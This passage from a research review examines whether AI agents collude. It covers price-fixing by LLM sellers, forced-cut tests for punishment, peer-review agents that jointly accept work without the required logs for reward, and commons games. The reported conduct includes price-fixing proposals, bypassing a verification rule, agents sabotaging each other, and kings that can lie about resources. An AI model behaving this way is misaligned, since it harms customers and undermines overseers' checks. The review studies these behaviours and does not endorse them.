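A second auction study, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, gave three buyers and three sellers an optional chat channel for eight rounds. Sellers using models from every major developer proposed minimum prices or agreed to take turns winning. A separate language model, o3, rated the legality of each game. The share of games it rated seriously anticompetitive ranged from 19% for one version of Grok 3 to 75% for Grok 4. Many of the quoted messages are clear proposals to fix prices, but the percentages are less reliable because they depend on one model's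 judgement and measure what agents wrote rather than how much prices rose.

### Traders who hold out

High prices in an auction can also come from poor bargaining. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, in which people who knew only their own valuations soon traded near the competitive price. The new version had 11 buyers and 11 sellers with different price limits. Supply and demand met at $2.00, with six trades per round.

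GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human result. Over five rounds, its average price fell from $2.33 to $2.13, and the traders' share of the possible gains rose from 79% to 91%. Individual prices still varied about three times as much as among Smith's participants. Markets run by the larger GPT-5.4 did worse. They completed only two to four trades per round on average, because the agents kept improving their offers by a cent and rarely closed a deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro's prices rose above $2.20 and did not move steadily towards the competitive level.

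A sellers' cartel would also reduce the number of trades, but it should raise the price. In the GPT-5.4 markets, the average price was below $2.00 in three of the five rounds, so both sides seem to have been holding out for better prices. Struski and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should be careful about treating high prices or one-cent undercuts as signs of collusion. This caution applies most directly to auctions such as those Agrawal and colleagues studied. It is less of a problem for Keppo and colleagues' study, because their short-sighted agents found the competitive price in the same market where patient agents stayed above it.

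### What the instructions contribute

Researchers told the agents to maximise profit, usually over a long period, in markets where all the sellers earn more if prices stay high. They often call the resulting high prices autonomous or emergent because nobody told the agents to collude, but charging high prices is a reasonable way to carry out the instruction to maximise profit. A firm would also want high prices, so the surplus test doesn't apply to these experiments.

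The wording of the prompt can move the result most of the way from collusion to competition. Fish and colleagues also tested a repeated auction in which two bidders value an item equally and the highest bid wins. In equilibrium, both bid the full value and earn nothing. Two prompts gave the bidders the same goal of maximising long-run profit but different reminders. With a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, the bidders earned 11.5% of the item's value on average. With a reminder that higher bids win more often, they bid close to the full value and earned 0.6%.

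Some prompts in the auctions with chat encouraged collusion more strongly. In Agrawal and colleagues' study, a message from the chief executive told agents that management was tracking the average price of completed trades, and threatened to decommission agents that did not keep healthy margins. The agents then got higher prices but lower total profit, which is consistent with the message's focus on average price. In *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, the prompt described the agent as purely an execution algorithm and placed risk checks outside its responsibilities. Without that framing, an agent might have been more cautious about fixing prices.

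Instructions meant to reduce collusion have limited effect. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) started from Fish and colleagues' profit prompt and compared several remedies over seven runs each. An added instruction lowered prices but generally left them above the Nash level. Changing the market worked better. A simulated regulator brought prices close to the Nash level, and an active new competitor pushed them below the benchmark for that market.

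### What training text might contribute

Language models are trained on text about price wars, cartels and antitrust cases, possibly including the research on pricing algorithms. Fish and colleagues think it plausible that this text influences the prices the models set, and warn that publicity about new cases could worsen the problem. They acknowledge that nobody can yet precisely trace a model's behaviour to particular documents.

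The speed at which language models settle on prices is the best indirect evidence that their training matters. Keppo and colleagues' pairs of patient language-model sellers settled after about 195 periods, while Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning agents needed hundreds of thousands. The language models clearly start with some useful ability, but it could be a general ability to read a table and predict a rival's response. Knowledge of cartels can't be necessary for high prices in this market, because the Q-learning agents reached them without being trained on any text.

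The agents' vocabulary is also inconclusive as evidence of collusion. In Lee's experiments, DeepSeek's notes mentioned price wars in 53% of cases and undercutting in 68%, more than any other model's, yet its single-model markets had the lowest prices. GPT's notes almost never mentioned collusion or cooperation, but its single-model markets had the highest prices.

Training can also lead a model to condemn price-fixing in its answers, though this may not affect the prices it sets. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 through ChatGPT whether it would lead them into a cartel, it answered no and described such conduct as illegal and unethical. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of three pricing runs, in one case citing concerns about price manipulation, although it was the only seller in the market. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would compare two models trained in the same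 way except that one had seen no text about pricing or cartels.

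## Experiments that force a defection, replace a partner or erase memory

Two sellers that keep charging the same high price may be deterring each other from undercutting, or neither may ever have tried it. The prices alone don't show which. Researchers can learn more by cutting one seller's price themselves, giving an agent a new partner, or erasing part of its memory.

Measuring how prices move together is a poor substitute for these experiments, because competing sellers' prices move together too. A seller's most profitable price usually falls when its rival's price falls. Fish and colleagues estimated how closely each language-model seller followed its rival's previous price, and *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* used the same method to look for rewards and punishments. Tran and Yu applied it to sellers running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b and told to consider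 only the current period. Those sellers had no reason to punish a rival, yet they followed each other's prices about twice as closely as Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 sellers had.

### One price cut in a copy of the market

Tran and Yu test for enforcement in four steps:

1. They run a market for a while and save its state, including every agent's history and notes.
2. They copy the market. In the copy, they replace one seller's price with a price 10% lower, for one period only.
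3. They let the original and the copy continue with the same random draws.
4. They compare the other seller's prices in the two versions.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced to cut its price to 1.63 in the copy. If its rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but 1.81 in the original, the rival has matched the full cut, a response of 1 per unit. A seller that only maximises its current profit would lower its price part of the way, to about 1.75. A response counts as punishment if it is clearly larger than this partial one and the forced cut is unprofitable for the seller that made it.

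A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the two versions share the same random draws and should differ only because of the cut. When copies were run without a cut, models run on the researchers' own machines gave identical answers 94 to 98% of the time. Models reached through OpenAI's service did so only 23 to 45% of the time, which makes those results noisier but doesn't bias them.

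*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* applied a similar correction to Q-learning agents, comparing the rival's response to a price cut with a short-sighted seller's. When the rival could see the cut, ordinary best replies accounted for a third to a half of the apparent punishment, and the evidence that the rest was punishment was inconclusive. Keeping the same partner also raised prices when the agents couldn't see each other's prices and so couldn't punish a cut.

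One of the three checks Tran and Yu added uses placebos, which are agents that cannot be colluding because they have no rival or care only about the current period. If a placebo produces the same outcome as the agents being tested, that outcome is not evidence of a cartel.

The second check multiplies every cost and price by ten, as if the currency had changed, which should leave a real strategy's collusion index unchanged. A seller that always adds 0.50 to its cost fails this check. When the cost is 1, its price index is 0.06, which looks competitive only because the fixed markup happens to put its price near the Nash price. When the cost is 10 and the Nash price is 14.73, its index is −0.94.

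For the third check, the researchers told some agents to punish deviations, to see whether the test would detect it. Sellers instructed to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with a period at the Nash price responded by 1.72 per unit. The test also detected punishment by traders with similar instructions when they could see each other's orders. When they could see only the total of all orders, they often punished random fluctuations and did not respond significantly to the real deviation. A negative result is therefore weaker evidence that agents are not punishing deviations in a market where they can barely observe each other.

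### Q-learners in two markets

In the pricing game that Calvano and colleagues made standard, Tran and Yu's Q-learning agents responded to a price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large. The initial cut lost money, so these agents passed both the benchmark test and the holding test.

When the researchers forced one agent to raise its price by 10%, however, its rival cut its own price by 1.26 times the size of the increase, so the agents had not learned a rule specifically against undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso had seen the same pattern. They also paired trained agents with a scripted opponent that starts at a cooperative price and permanently punishes any cut. They report that the agents undercut this opponent and put up with the punishment, even though they could have cooperated. The agents' responses can make a one-period cut unprofitable for a familiar partner even if the agents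 don't understand threats in general.

The second market is for a financial asset. Two traders know what the asset is worth, other people place random orders, and a market maker who sees only the total of all orders sets the price. A large purchase gives a trader more of an underpriced asset but also pushes up the price that both traders pay. Both would earn more if they both traded less, so a cartel in this market restricts orders instead of raising prices.

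In Tran and Yu's experiment, Q-learners moved 86% of the way from the Nash quantity to the cartel quantity. When one was forced to trade more aggressively, the other did not react, and the deviation gained 23% of a period's Nash profit. Agents set to maximize only current-period profit traded even less, so the threat of punishment can't explain the low trading. It was caused by over-pruning, in which agents abandon large orders after a few unlucky results. When the agents could also learn from orders they had not placed, trading returned to about the Nash level.

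The same learning method can thus produce a cartel-like index with enforcement in one market and without it in another.

### Language models trained against different rivals

Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning to train small language models, mostly the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Before training, this model charged far more than the monopoly price and earned 13% of the Nash profit. What it learned depended on the rival it trained against.

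In self-play, the model learned to charge its cost plus 0.50, close to the Nash price, and to ignore the other seller. A second version trained against a tit-for-tat rival, which always copied the model's previous price. This version learned that cutting its price would only bring its rival's price down, and kept its own price high.

A third version trained against a rival that normally charged the monopoly price but cheated by cutting it by 10 to 25% in about half the periods. The only way to stop the cheating was a price war, which meant responding once with a price at least 0.10 below both the Nash price and the rival's price. The rival then stopped cheating for ten periods. The model never learned to do this and instead learned to match each cut.

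The researchers then paired each trained model with a copy of itself and forced a 10% price cut. The table also includes GPT-5.2, a prompted model, and the Q-learners, whose forced cut was the one most profitable for a single period.

| Sellers | Profit index | Response per unit of the cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 0.86 | 1.30 | No |
| Qwen3, self-play | 0.10 | 0.00 | No |
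| Qwen3, trained against tit-for-tat | 0.96 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen3, trained against a cheater (first run) | 0.96 | 1.00 | No |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.27 | 1.01 | Not clearly |

The pairs in the two rows with an index of 0.96 cannot be distinguished by their prices or profits. Both charged exactly twice their cost in nearly every period and earned about one and a half times the Nash profit. But the models from the tit-for-tat training had learned only to avoid undercutting for fear of punishment. Neither punished the other, so either could have undercut at a profit. When the researchers put one model of each kind in the same market, prices were again the same, and the forced cuts showed that only the cheater-trained seller punished undercutting.

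Even that enforcement was weak. A seller that cuts its price by 10%, from 2.00 to 1.80, gains 0.395 times one period's Nash profit. In the next period, it returns to 2.00 while its rival copies the 1.80, which costs it 0.434 times Nash profit. If the sellers keep alternating like this, cutting loses money only for a seller with a discount factor above 0.91. Smaller cuts are profitable even when the rival matches them, because 2.00 is above the monopoly price and both sellers earn more at a slightly lower price.

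Seven of the nine training runs against the cheater produced pairs that held a high price. In the other two, the copies pushed each other's prices down to cost or below. In four of the seven high-price runs, the pairs made a 10% price cut unprofitable, though only narrowly in two of them. With only nine runs in total, the true share that would make such a cut unprofitable could be anywhere from 14 to 79%.

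Training did not reward these models for sustaining a cartel. They learned to match a rival's price cut because doing so won back some customers at once, and the rival returned to its high price anyway. This habit could enforce high prices when a model faced another seller that kept its price high, whether its own copy or the model trained against tit-for-tat. Competing firms could unknowingly create this situation by deploying the same model. However, the enforcement does not seem to strengthen with further training of this kind. After one of the four models trained for another 50 rounds against its copy, a 10% cut had become slightly profitable.

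A price war would have earned the language model about 5% more than matching, but the model almost never tried one, starting only 5 to 23 per run in roughly 40,000 responses to cheating. The training method plays several sessions from the same starting point and reinforces whatever did better than the group's average, so it can't reinforce an action that doesn't occur in any of them. Q-learners, which try every price at random, found the price war in 49 of 50 runs, using thirty times as much experience. When the researchers replaced one response in ten with a price war during training, the language model learned it in all four runs. In three of those runs, it then used the price war only in situations like those where the researchers had forced it.

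These results come from briefly trained models with at most 4 billion parameters. Untrained models with up to 32 billion parameters were no more likely to try a price war, but that is weak evidence of how a much larger model would behave after training.

### What prompted models write and what they do

Tran and Yu tested nine models that set prices from a prompt, without further training. Only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. After one copy cut its price by 10%, the others lowered theirs by 1.01 for each unit of the cut, compared with 0.37 for a seller that considers only immediate profit. But only two of GPT-5.2's eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not significantly above the Nash level.

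One GPT-5.2 seller's written plan said to "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". The researchers restored one of the cartel-like sessions with the same prices, history and plans, but changed one sentence of the instructions so that only the current period's profit counted. The seller still had its plan, but its response to a cut fell to 0.40 per unit, about what a short-sighted seller's would be. This result comes from a single session with four forced cuts. If it holds up, the plan affected the seller's behavior only because the model's objective gave it a reason to follow the plan.

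Other models wrote about punishment without carrying it out. Price wars or retaliation came up in 46% of GPT-5.2's responses and in up to 16% of the open-weight models' responses, but none of the open-weight models retaliated. Traders running on Qwen3-8B could send each other a message each period, and about four in five of their messages proposed acting together. More than half proposed trading more, whereas a cartel in that market would trade less. None contained a threat, and no trader responded to a deviation.

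The small models that learned to match a cheater's price cuts output only a price, with no notes, so a monitor reading their output would have found no plan to collude. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) compared the causes that pricing agents gave for their decisions with the causes inferred from their behaviour. In markets with three sellers, GPT-5's account matched its behaviour better than any other model's did, yet its prices stayed above the Nash level. Those prices alone don't establish collusion, but an agent can explain its decisions accurately and still set prices that regulators would want to examine.

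Researchers can still use what an agent writes to decide what to test. GPT-5.2's plans correctly described how it would respond to a cut under its original instructions.

### Two agents that stop checking each other's work

Forced price cuts test whether members maintain a collusive arrangement. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tests whether such an arrangement survives a change of incentive or partner, using pairs of language-model agents that review each other's work.

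In each episode, both agents check a piece of code for bugs. They then exchange evidence in two rounds of messages of up to 200 characters, and each accepts or rejects its partner's work. Under the rules, an agent may accept only if it has received the complete log of its partner's checks. These logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, too long to fit in the messages, so the rules always require the agents to reject. But each agent earns 10 points for a correct verdict on its partner's work, and another 10 if its partner's verdict on its own work is correct. Since most of the work is sound, accepting usually earns more points than rejecting.

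Cahyono counts an episode as collusive when both agents accept. Agents that never received rewards always rejected, providing a baseline. With rewards, many pairs gradually began to accept summaries in place of the logs. After a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and resumed it several times, making one change each time. The experiment used 15 such histories each from Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

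| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops, all memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
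| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Reward continues, both replaced | 12% | 79% | 16% |

The behaviour clearly continued after the reward that had produced it was removed. Also removing the instruction to maximise reward did not change GPT-6-Luna's behaviour. The penalty results are less striking than they look, because a 10-point penalty only cancels the 10 points that a correct acceptance earns. Accepting sound work therefore earned no net points, but it scored no worse than rejecting it.

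Wiping both agents' memories ended the behaviour in every history. Deleting only the messages, the private reflections or the reasons for past verdicts ended it in just one of nine combinations of model and deleted part. In a small follow-up with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that could remember only their last few episodes kept accepting for a while without reward, but stopped as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. At least in this model, the habit depended on remembering past rewards and did not sustain itself.

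When Cahyono replaced one agent after the reward had stopped, the remaining agent often went on accepting work without the complete log. DeepSeek did so in 99% of its verdicts, GPT-6-Luna in 73% and Gemini in 56%. The newcomer never accepted such work. If the reward continued, newcomers began to accept it too, and within five episodes the pair had twice accepted each other's work in 15 of 30 runs with DeepSeek, 15 of 15 with GPT-6-Luna and 13 of 15 with Gemini. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model.

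The most effective remedy was to remove the message limit, so that agents could send complete logs and follow the rule. When Cahyono did this and planted faulty work, the agents that had been colluding accepted it in 0 of 45, 0 of 45 and 2 of 45 cases. Agents with no memory did almost the same, so the colluding agents had evidently not become willing to approve anything their partner produced.

Further tests on GPT-6-Luna support this. When an auditor asked whether the complete log had arrived, agents with a history of collusion lied in none of 60 cases, even though an honest "no" would take 10 points from their partner. When their partner had warned that work might be wrong, they accepted it in only 2 of 27 cases. "Collusion" is a strong word for this behaviour, because the agents had jointly abandoned a rule they couldn't satisfy but showed little sign of protecting each other.

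The study has one main task. It includes only pairs that began colluding within ten episodes, which may make collusion look more persistent than it usually is. In a smaller version with database searches, telling GPT-6-Luna pairs that the reward had ended nearly stopped the collusion, and both agents accepted in only 1 of 25 episodes.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Tran and Yu found that collusion among language models is rare and fragile, and that changing one sentence of the objective stopped GPT-5.2 from punishing, even though its notes were intact. Cahyono found that changing the incentive often made little difference as long as the agents kept their memories. The two studies used different models, but the incentives in their tasks seem to explain the different results better.

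A seller in a cartel can earn more for a period by undercutting the others, so something has to deter it. In Cahyono's task, an agent that accepts sound work earns its 10 points whatever its partner does, so neither agent gains by leaving the arrangement. The holding test has little to detect because the arrangement can persist without punishment. Once the reward has stopped, only the rule itself gives the agents a reason to change.

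Cahyono also tried the replacement experiment in the standard pricing game, with GPT-6-Luna as both sellers. Three of five markets reached collusive prices. Prices stayed in the collusive range in all 30 later periods when both sellers remained, but in only 9 of 30 when a newcomer replaced one of them. The newcomers opened above the monopoly price, so the replacement broke the pattern without restoring competition, even though the result looks more like the fragility that earlier pricing studies found. Cahyono therefore treats the pilot as unusable for testing persistence, and three markets would be too few to settle the question anyway.

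Mixing types of agent can also prevent collusion. Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learner that had already trained against another Q-learner. The language model tried to establish a high price, but the Q-learner did not respond, and no lasting collusion emerged.

### Whether the habit belongs to the pair or to each agent

Q-learners' high prices depend on the particular pair, since they collapse when an agent gets a new partner. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that even pairs with identical outcomes had often learned very different strategies. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso distinguish what their agents learned, which is a property only of the pair, from deterrence, which would be a property of an individual agent. The learned behavior is collective in that sense, but it does not survive a change of partner.

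The agents in Cahyono's experiment are close to the opposite case. After a change of partner, the habit survives only in the memory of the remaining agent, which keeps accepting unverified work while the newcomer rejects everything. The survival test is whether the group's tendency persists, and without the reward the joint behaviour ended as soon as one member left.

The return of collusion when the reward continued is harder to interpret. The group might have passed the practice on to its new member, or the newcomer might have learned from the reward alone, as the original agents did. Among GPT-6-Luna pairs in which both agents were new, each accepted 31% of the time, and both accepted in 12% of episodes. A remaining colluder accepted 75% of the time, so even if its new partner behaved like any other new agent, both would accept in about 23% of episodes. The actual figure was 33%, and the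 newcomer's acceptance rate of 40% was not reliably higher than 31%. Much of the faster return can therefore be explained by the remaining colluder's willingness to accept, without either agent influencing the other.

The Gemini results are better evidence of influence. Gemini newcomers accepted 49% of the time when paired with a colluder, compared with 22% when both agents were new, and the difference appeared in 13 of 15 histories. But without the reward, newcomers of all three models rejected every time, even though they exchanged messages with a partner that was still accepting. A stronger test would replace the second original agent after the newcomer had learned to accept, then stop the reward and check whether the two replacements kept accepting.

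## Experiments on shared resources that can be exhausted

Pricing agents gain by not undercutting each other, but their customers pay more. In games where agents share a fishery or an orchard, they also gain by limiting their harvests, but nobody outside the group loses, so researchers have used these games mainly to study what makes agents cooperate. The agents may take all they can, agree to limits or keep others away from the resource, and these behaviours need very different amounts of coordination.

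### Apples that stop growing back

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put twelve agents in a grid world where each earned a reward for every apple it collected. An apple could grow back only if there were other apples within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
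| None | 0 | Never |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

Once an agent took the last apple in a patch, no more apples grew there until the game restarted after 1,000 steps. Agents could also fire a beam that removed any agent in its path from the game for 25 steps. The beam did not directly change either agent's reward, but the removed agent could not collect apples while it was out, and the agent that fired spent time chasing and aiming.

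Each agent learned from its own view and its own reward, using a neural-network version of Q-learning. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. Groups went through three phases:

1. For about 900 games, apples stayed plentiful. The agents began by moving at random, gradually learned to head for dense patches, and stopped firing the beam because it brought them nothing.
2. They then became too good at harvesting. They stripped the map about halfway through each game, and at the lowest point they collected less than half as many apples as they had by moving at random.
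3. After about 1,500 games, they discovered that removing a rival left more apples for them when apples were scarce. They later fired the beam even when apples were plentiful. Harvests recovered to slightly above their original level, and the apples lasted the whole game.

In the third phase, the beam kept some agents out of the game at any moment, so fewer were harvesting. The agents had not learned restraint. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents often exhausted the apples before the game ended.

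The researchers used four measures because total reward alone would have hidden much of this. Efficiency is the group's total harvest. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples, which is about step 500 if they spread the harvest evenly over the game and 250 if they take everything in the first half. Peace is the average number of agents not serving a time-out. Equality is 1 when all agents collect the same amount and falls as the harvest becomes more uneven, so it is 0.75 for two agents that collect 30 and 10 apples. In the third phase, efficiency and sustainability rose while peace fell.

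A healthy stock is therefore weaker evidence of coordination than it looks. These groups did better than the uncoordinated benchmark, in which agents exhaust the resource, but they did so by shooting at competitors. They did not limit their own harvests or single out agents that took too much.

### Territory without an agreement

Perolat and colleagues then gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. It learned to keep the others out of a small part of the map, although the researchers had not programmed a rule of ownership or rewarded it for defending territory. It collected more apples than the others did and kept its own stock healthy, while they stripped most of the remaining map. Economists would expect this difference, because an agent that controls a patch bears the whole loss from overharvesting it.

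When all twelve agents had the beam and walls divided the map into regions with one entrance each, the first agent to learn how to guard a region could take most of the reward for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally productive, but never did if one region was richer. When regions had more entrances, or the map had no walls, learning first gave no lasting advantage.

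The researchers also simulated groups that mixed agents trained to use the beam with agents trained not to. By late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam, whatever the others did, but the average reward was highest when seven of the agents didn't use it. Because exclusion benefited the individual agent but reduced the group's harvest, a shared goal is a poor explanation for it.

In an earlier experiment, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained agents in a game called Gathering, where they also collected apples and could tag a rival. Agents learned to be aggressive when apples were scarce and were less likely to fight when apples were plentiful. The researchers then treated the behaviours learned under plenty and under scarcity as two possible moves and calculated the rewards for each pairing. When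 the result was a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent scored higher by being aggressive whatever the other did, but both scored higher if neither was aggressive than if both were.

These experiments showed that individual reward is enough to produce depletion, fighting and private territory. But the agents needed hundreds or thousands of games to discover each behaviour, and they couldn't negotiate, which is how people usually settle such problems. Language models differ on both points because they can read the rules before the first harvest and talk to each other.

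### Language models at the lake

The fishery from the first section comes from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues built for language models. The remaining stock doubles each month, up to 100 tons. Five copies of a model privately choose how much to catch, then see and discuss one another's catches. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months.

The safe catch depends on the stock. Suppose a month starts with 60 tons of fish. The fishers can take 30 tons, or 6 each, and the other 30 will double to 60. If they take the 10 tons each that would be safe in a full lake, only 10 tons remain and the stock recovers to just 20. If they take 2 tons each, 50 remain and the lake is full again a month later.

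Piatti and colleagues also wrote versions about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, with the same arithmetic. They ran each model 15 times across the three versions. The results from 2024 were poor:

| Model | Runs lasting 12 months | Average survival (months) | Average total per agent (maximum 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62 |
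| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 32 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20 to 24 |

The weakest models usually emptied the resource in the first month, before they could talk. This looks more like a failure of reasoning than greed. When the researchers asked each model separately to choose a harvest, no model chose a sustainable one more than 30% of the time. Models that chose sustainable harvests more often also lasted longer in the simulation.

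*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with eight of the original models, running each three times. The same models succeeded and failed as in the original study. Among the models added, DeepSeek-V3 survived every run and caught 119 of the possible 120 tons per fisher. GPT-4o also survived every run but caught only 71 tons per fisher, leaving many fish it could safely have taken.

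They then tested the reverse problem, in which agents sharing a house had to remove rubbish before it made the house unlivable. The rules were mathematically equivalent to the fishery's. Of the eleven models tested in both, eight survived every run in the house, compared with three in the fishery. The agents discussed taking turns, which they never did when fishing. A model's record in the fishery is therefore a poor guide to whether it will cooperate in general, because describing a mathematically equivalent problem differently can change the outcome.

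### A queue that almost nobody got through

Agents that have no way to coordinate can exhaust a resource much faster. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. The agents soon started background programs that checked 30 times a second whether the system would accept their jobs. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted only 117 jobs.

Anthropic attributes such failures to the similarity between copies of one model. A tactic that might help one agent becomes useless when all of them adopt it. The agents were not in conflict, unlike those in another Anthropic experiment, whose conflicting tasks led them to sabotage each other. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for using the system, but adds that this depends on how readily the model collaborates.

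The agents were getting in each other's way, although their thousands of identical requests could look like a coordinated attack from outside. They may have sent far more requests than their jobs needed, but they gained very little, so they did not acquire the surplus of resources that would count as evidence of a collective drive.

The agents that emptied the lakes and jammed the queue failed to act as a group. Holding back requires cooperation, because an agent that leaves fish in the lake gains only if the others leave some too. A lone agent with a beam could keep others away without coordinating, but a coalition has to choose its members and agree on whom to exclude.

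### Agreeing to hold back

Piatti and colleagues tested the effect of conversation by preventing agents from talking to each other, using the four models that had survived in more than 10% of their runs. Without conversation, overuse of the resource rose by about 22%. In most of the conversations they examined, agents agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level.

The agents relied on persuasion much more than threats. Another language model classified 54% of their statements as negotiation, 45% as information, and the remaining 1% as either excuses or punishment. A human checker agreed with its more detailed labels only 72% of the time, so the exact shares are uncertain, but punishment was clearly rare. Agents expressed concern when someone took far more than the limit. This is some evidence that they acted to maintain the arrangement, though much weaker than evidence from a test that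 forced an agent to overfish and measured whether it gained.

One experiment tested whether a group's limit on harvesting would survive the arrival of a greedy newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents managed the resource for three months before a fifth joined them. The newcomer had not seen the earlier months and was told to maximise its own profit and disregard the others' welfare. The share of runs lasting 12 months fell from 53% to 33%, and equality fell from 0.94 to 0.72. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large harvest at first and reduced it after talking to the others. So a group could sometimes pass on its limit to a member with a different aim, but the test was limited because the four founders were still there to explain it.

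Curvo and colleagues found similarly uneven influence between models. GPT-4o-mini always emptied the lake in the first month when it fished with its own copies. A single GPT-4o-mini agent fishing with four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished once, then accepted their proposed limit and helped the lake survive for all 12 months. With three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake survived in one run in three. GPT-4-turbo had always preserved the lake when fishing only with its own copies, but four GPT-4-turbo agents failed when fishing with one GPT-4o-mini agent, and those runs lasted less than four months on average. Arguing for restraint may not help if the first harvest has already taken most of the fish.

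Agents also did better after considering what would happen if everyone acted as they did, which philosophers call universalization. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Average survival rose by four months. In the reproduction, four models that had emptied the lake within two months lasted all twelve with the added sentence. However, the stated amount was the sustainable limit, so the sentence also gave agents a number that many models had been calculating incorrectly. Testing the effect of universalization alone would require prompting agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, without telling them the limit.

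In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added a description of the group's relationships to every agent's instructions. It covered how favourably members regarded one another, how much they trusted one another or how they responded to one another's proposals. The agents had no shared history to support these descriptions. Groups of three managed the fishery better when the described relationships were entirely positive than when they were entirely negative, and the difference was statistically clear in 10 of 12 combinations of model and relationship.

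Describing the agents' relationships as positive did not reliably improve results compared with giving no description. With five agents, GPT-4.1 hardly changed, Llama-3.3-70B improved substantially in several arrangements, and two other models had both gains and losses. Groups of three usually did worse when the agents were told their relationships were neutral than when relationships were not mentioned.

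The same study suggests that some apparent cooperation is only a readiness to agree. In a quiz, Shen and colleagues told a group of three different models either to be receptive to each other's opinions or to resist them. Receptive groups that began by disagreeing reached consensus on 77% of questions, compared with 34% for resistant groups. But only 58% of the receptive groups' agreed answers were correct, compared with 67% of the resistant groups'. At the lake, receptive agents might adopt the first limit proposed, whether or not it was sensible.

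### One agent with more power

In GovSim, every agent has the same rights. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) adapted a laboratory experiment with people to test what happens when one agent has more power. Four copies of a model share a pool that starts at $120 and can last for up to 12 rounds. What they leave doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. An agent that takes $3 more therefore gains $0.25 overall, because it earns $1 from taking but loses $0.75 from its share of the remainder, while each of the other three loses $0.75.

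When the agents are equal, all four choose at once. A "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same $30 limit. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In the fourth version, the king can also lie to the others about the size of the pool. The table shows what percentage of five runs lasted all 12 rounds.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
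|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Five of these six models always preserved the pool when the agents were equal, even though the agents couldn't talk to each other. That is much better than most of the 2024 fishery results, but this game is easier in one respect, because it also rewards agents for what they leave in the pool.

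Most of the kings acted against their own interest. If the three other agents take $15 each, $75 remains. A king that also takes $15 earns $20, and the pool returns to $120. A king that takes all $75 earns $25 and ends the game, so it gains $5 once and gives up $20 in every later round. Taking everything makes sense only in the last round, and in two surviving runs that Borah describes, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until then. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96% of what was left and destroyed the pool in the first round.

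All six models scored at least 92% on questions about whether to take everything at once or harvest sustainably over several rounds, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the collapses. Across eleven models, survival was lower when the dominant agent took more of the remaining pool (a correlation of −0.86). Some of that relationship is automatic, since an agent that takes nearly everything leaves too little for the pool to recover. But the cause is still a single agent, so these collapses are weak evidence about collective behaviour. The other agents could not organise against the dominant agent because they could neither talk nor punish.

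Like the kings, the lone beam user in Perolat and colleagues' study had power that the other agents lacked. But the beam user could keep its patch to itself, and it had learned over thousands of games what happened when it overharvested. The kings had to share the regrown pool and had only the rules and a summary of earlier rounds to guide them.

### Voting on who must leave

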